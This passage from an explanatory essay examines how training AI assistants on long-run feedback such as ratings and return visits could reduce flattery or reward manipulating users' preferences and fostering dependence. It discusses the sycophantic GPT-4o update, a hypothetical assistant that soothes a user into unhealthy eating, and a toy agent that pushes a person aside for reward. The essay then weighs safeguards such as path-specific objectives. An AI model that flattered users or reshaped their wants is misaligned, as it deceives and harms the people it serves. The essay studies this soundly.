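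But this kind of selection is much weaker than training. Eight decisions about whether to keep a new version carry no more information than eight coin flips. That is far too little to produce an elaborate plan for changing someone, though it could favour a general trait such as warmth. A simpler explanation for the engagement gains is that the new characters were more fun to talk to. Meta could check by moving some users back to the old version after the test. If they still used it more than people who had stayed on it throughout, the new version would have had a lasting effect on them, perhaps by changing a habit or a want.

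OpenAI's decisions have also depended partly on return visits. In the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (November 2025), Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that users in a live comparison were more likely to come back daily to the version of GPT-4o behind the sycophantic April update. Users' existing liking for flattery would explain this result, but the measure would also have favoured a version that made people dependent on it.

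In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cared more about whether people finished what they came to do than about time spent or clicks. It also said it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. But people could also return because they are attached to ChatGPT, and we can't tell which from return visits alone.

Research on training over longer interactions is advancing, but mostly within a single conversation. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) calls reinforcement learning for multi-turn collaboration an urgent but open problem. Users' behavior varies so much that it is hard to train a model to estimate how much each turn contributed to the outcome. The paper's method learns to divide a reward for the outcome among the turns. *Training User Simulators with Latent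 Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains small assistants in whole conversations with simulated users, then tests them on 1,024 tasks, each with a checklist of 10 to 12 requirements.

Assigning credit across sessions would be harder still, because other things happen to the user between conversations, and a rating in March may have little to do with an answer in February. A company with hundreds of millions of users might still have enough data to detect a connection. None of these companies or papers describes training an assistant on one person's reactions over several weeks. The closest commercial practice is choosing between finished versions of an assistant.

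### How long-run feedback could reduce flattery

Long-run feedback might reduce flattery as it does clickbait. If users tire of praise after a few weeks, training an assistant on their total ratings over those weeks would encourage it to use less. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the appeal of warmth faded, which suggests that the appeal of praise could too, although the trial did not isolate praise.

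Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that companies should offer at least one widely accessible mode that they train and evaluate for long-term well-being. Users would choose whether to turn it on, and whether the assistant simply carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them like a coach. They could overrule it when they disagreed. Success would depend on later outcomes such as less regret and steady progress towards a goal. For example, an assistant that told the user to cut the wedding speech would get credit if the guests laughed.

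Ratings given after the consequences are known can also correct for misplaced trust. In ordinary RLHF, a rater who judges advice has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself can distort that prediction. A shopping assistant that says a television has a feature it lacks may please the customer until they try to use the feature. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang and colleagues (2025) therefore simulate what happens after the advice and collect the rating only then. In their tests, which included evaluations by people, assistants trained this way served users' goals better than those trained with ordinary RLHF.

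This is good evidence that delaying a rating can remove the reward for a false claim, but weaker evidence about changes in what people want. The customer discovers that the television lacks the feature because their goal has stayed the same. The assistant that urged someone to break off contact with their sister would still get a good rating in hindsight, because by then the person would care less about family and would approve of the advice.

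Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem with training on future satisfaction. In their example, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant learned in training that soothing her worries satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. So it supports her unhealthy eating, and in the end she is truly satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

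Some measures of well-being share this weakness. Regret can fall because someone makes better decisions or because they stop minding bad ones. Progress towards a goal Alice recorded at the start, such as cooking at home five days a week, is harder to inflate by changing her mind. But this measure would also hold her to that goal if she later had a good reason to give it up.

Anderson and colleagues note that companies rarely observe the later effects of a conversation, and that training tends to rely instead on plentiful signals such as engagement. A company that meant to train for well-being could therefore end up training on return visits, which can increase when users become attached.

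The benefits of a long horizon also depend on whose judgement supplies the reward. If a frozen reward model scored every reply in many simulated sessions, the assistant would gain nothing by lowering the user's standards, but its reward for praise also wouldn't fall as the user tired of it. In the clickbait example, scoring every step by the user's original, trusting state makes clickbait the best choice at any horizon, because the user's loss of trust never lowers the reward. An assistant trained this way could keep flattering a user who had become sick of it.

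Training on users' own reactions could penalize flattery they have tired of, but it could also reward the assistant for making them want more of it. Which effect is stronger depends on how users change, and the trials so far suggest that they become harder to please but more inclined to return. Training on ratings therefore seems more likely to stop flattery, while training on return visits seems more likely to encourage attachment.

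### Safeguards and what they cost

A developer could try to keep the benefits of later feedback while removing the reward for changing the user. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* for any "delicate" part of the world, meaning one for which a good reward is hard to specify and which deliberate action could easily harm. A person's political beliefs are one example.

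An ordinary objective counts all the reward that follows from an action *a*, including reward that arrives because the action changed the delicate part, Z. A path-specific objective leaves out the effects that pass through Z. If U is the total reward and ā is a default action, such as a plain and honest reply, the two objectives are:

Ordinary: choose *a* to maximize E[U(a, Z_a)]

Path-specific: choose *a* to maximize E[U(a, Z_ā)]

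Z_a is how the user's standards would develop after action *a*, and Z_ā is how they would develop after the default. In the example of the critical friend, the ordinary objective counts the later ratings of 7.5. The path-specific objective instead counts the ratings the user would have given the same sessions if their standards had developed under the default. This removes the extra half point but not the early loss in ratings, so the campaign no longer raises the total.

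Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point because the ice cream melts before the agent arrives. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, though, it takes the short route. Similarly, an assistant with this objective would have no incentive to make someone dependent, but could still take advantage of a dependence that had already developed.

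A path-specific objective could stop a model from moving from flattery to deliberately changing the user's preferences, but the model would still flatter. The user's existing fondness for praise is part of the default, so flattering answers would still earn extra reward. Preventing flattery would require better judgements of the answers.

The method also wouldn't prevent side effects. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in Krueger and colleagues' toy news recommender, where readers become more interested in whatever they see. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in readers' interests but didn't stop it, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method makes people safe only if they are "stable", meaning that a system that isn't trying to change them is unlikely to change them for the worse. This assumption looks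 doubtful for companion chatbots, because users in Kirk and colleagues' trial grew more attached to models that weren't rewarded for increasing attachment.

The greatest difficulty is estimating Z_ā. A company could give some users a plain assistant and measure how their standards change on average. But if a particular user has had a month of flattering conversations, the company can't observe how that user would have rated the latest answer with the standards they would have had after a month of plain ones. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments alone can't identify these quantities for effects more than one step ahead. A developer has to add assumptions or use a simulation, so the safeguard depends on how accurately it models the way people change.

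Other safeguards limit the change itself. The penalty on preference shifts in Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulation worked, but it reduced engagement considerably. A stricter rule from their 2024 paper would allow only policies that leave a person's development exactly as it would have been without the system. In most of the paper's examples, the best such policy is to do nothing, which wouldn't help someone who wants a tutor or a coach. A looser alternative scores the system by the views the person would have come to hold without it. That score would not reward helping people improve beyond that point, and the system would still push Derek to become a poet.

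The cheapest safeguard is to keep training myopic and stop choosing between versions of the assistant by how often users return. The company would then lose what it can learn from long-run feedback about stale praise and bad advice. It could recover some of this by showing the outcomes to raters who had never used the assistant. They would see that the guests yawned or that the family had split, and their standards would not have shifted after a month of flattery. But this would be expensive and intrusive, and it would replace the user's values with the raters'. A rater who found opera dull might see little value in a course that had taught someone to love it.
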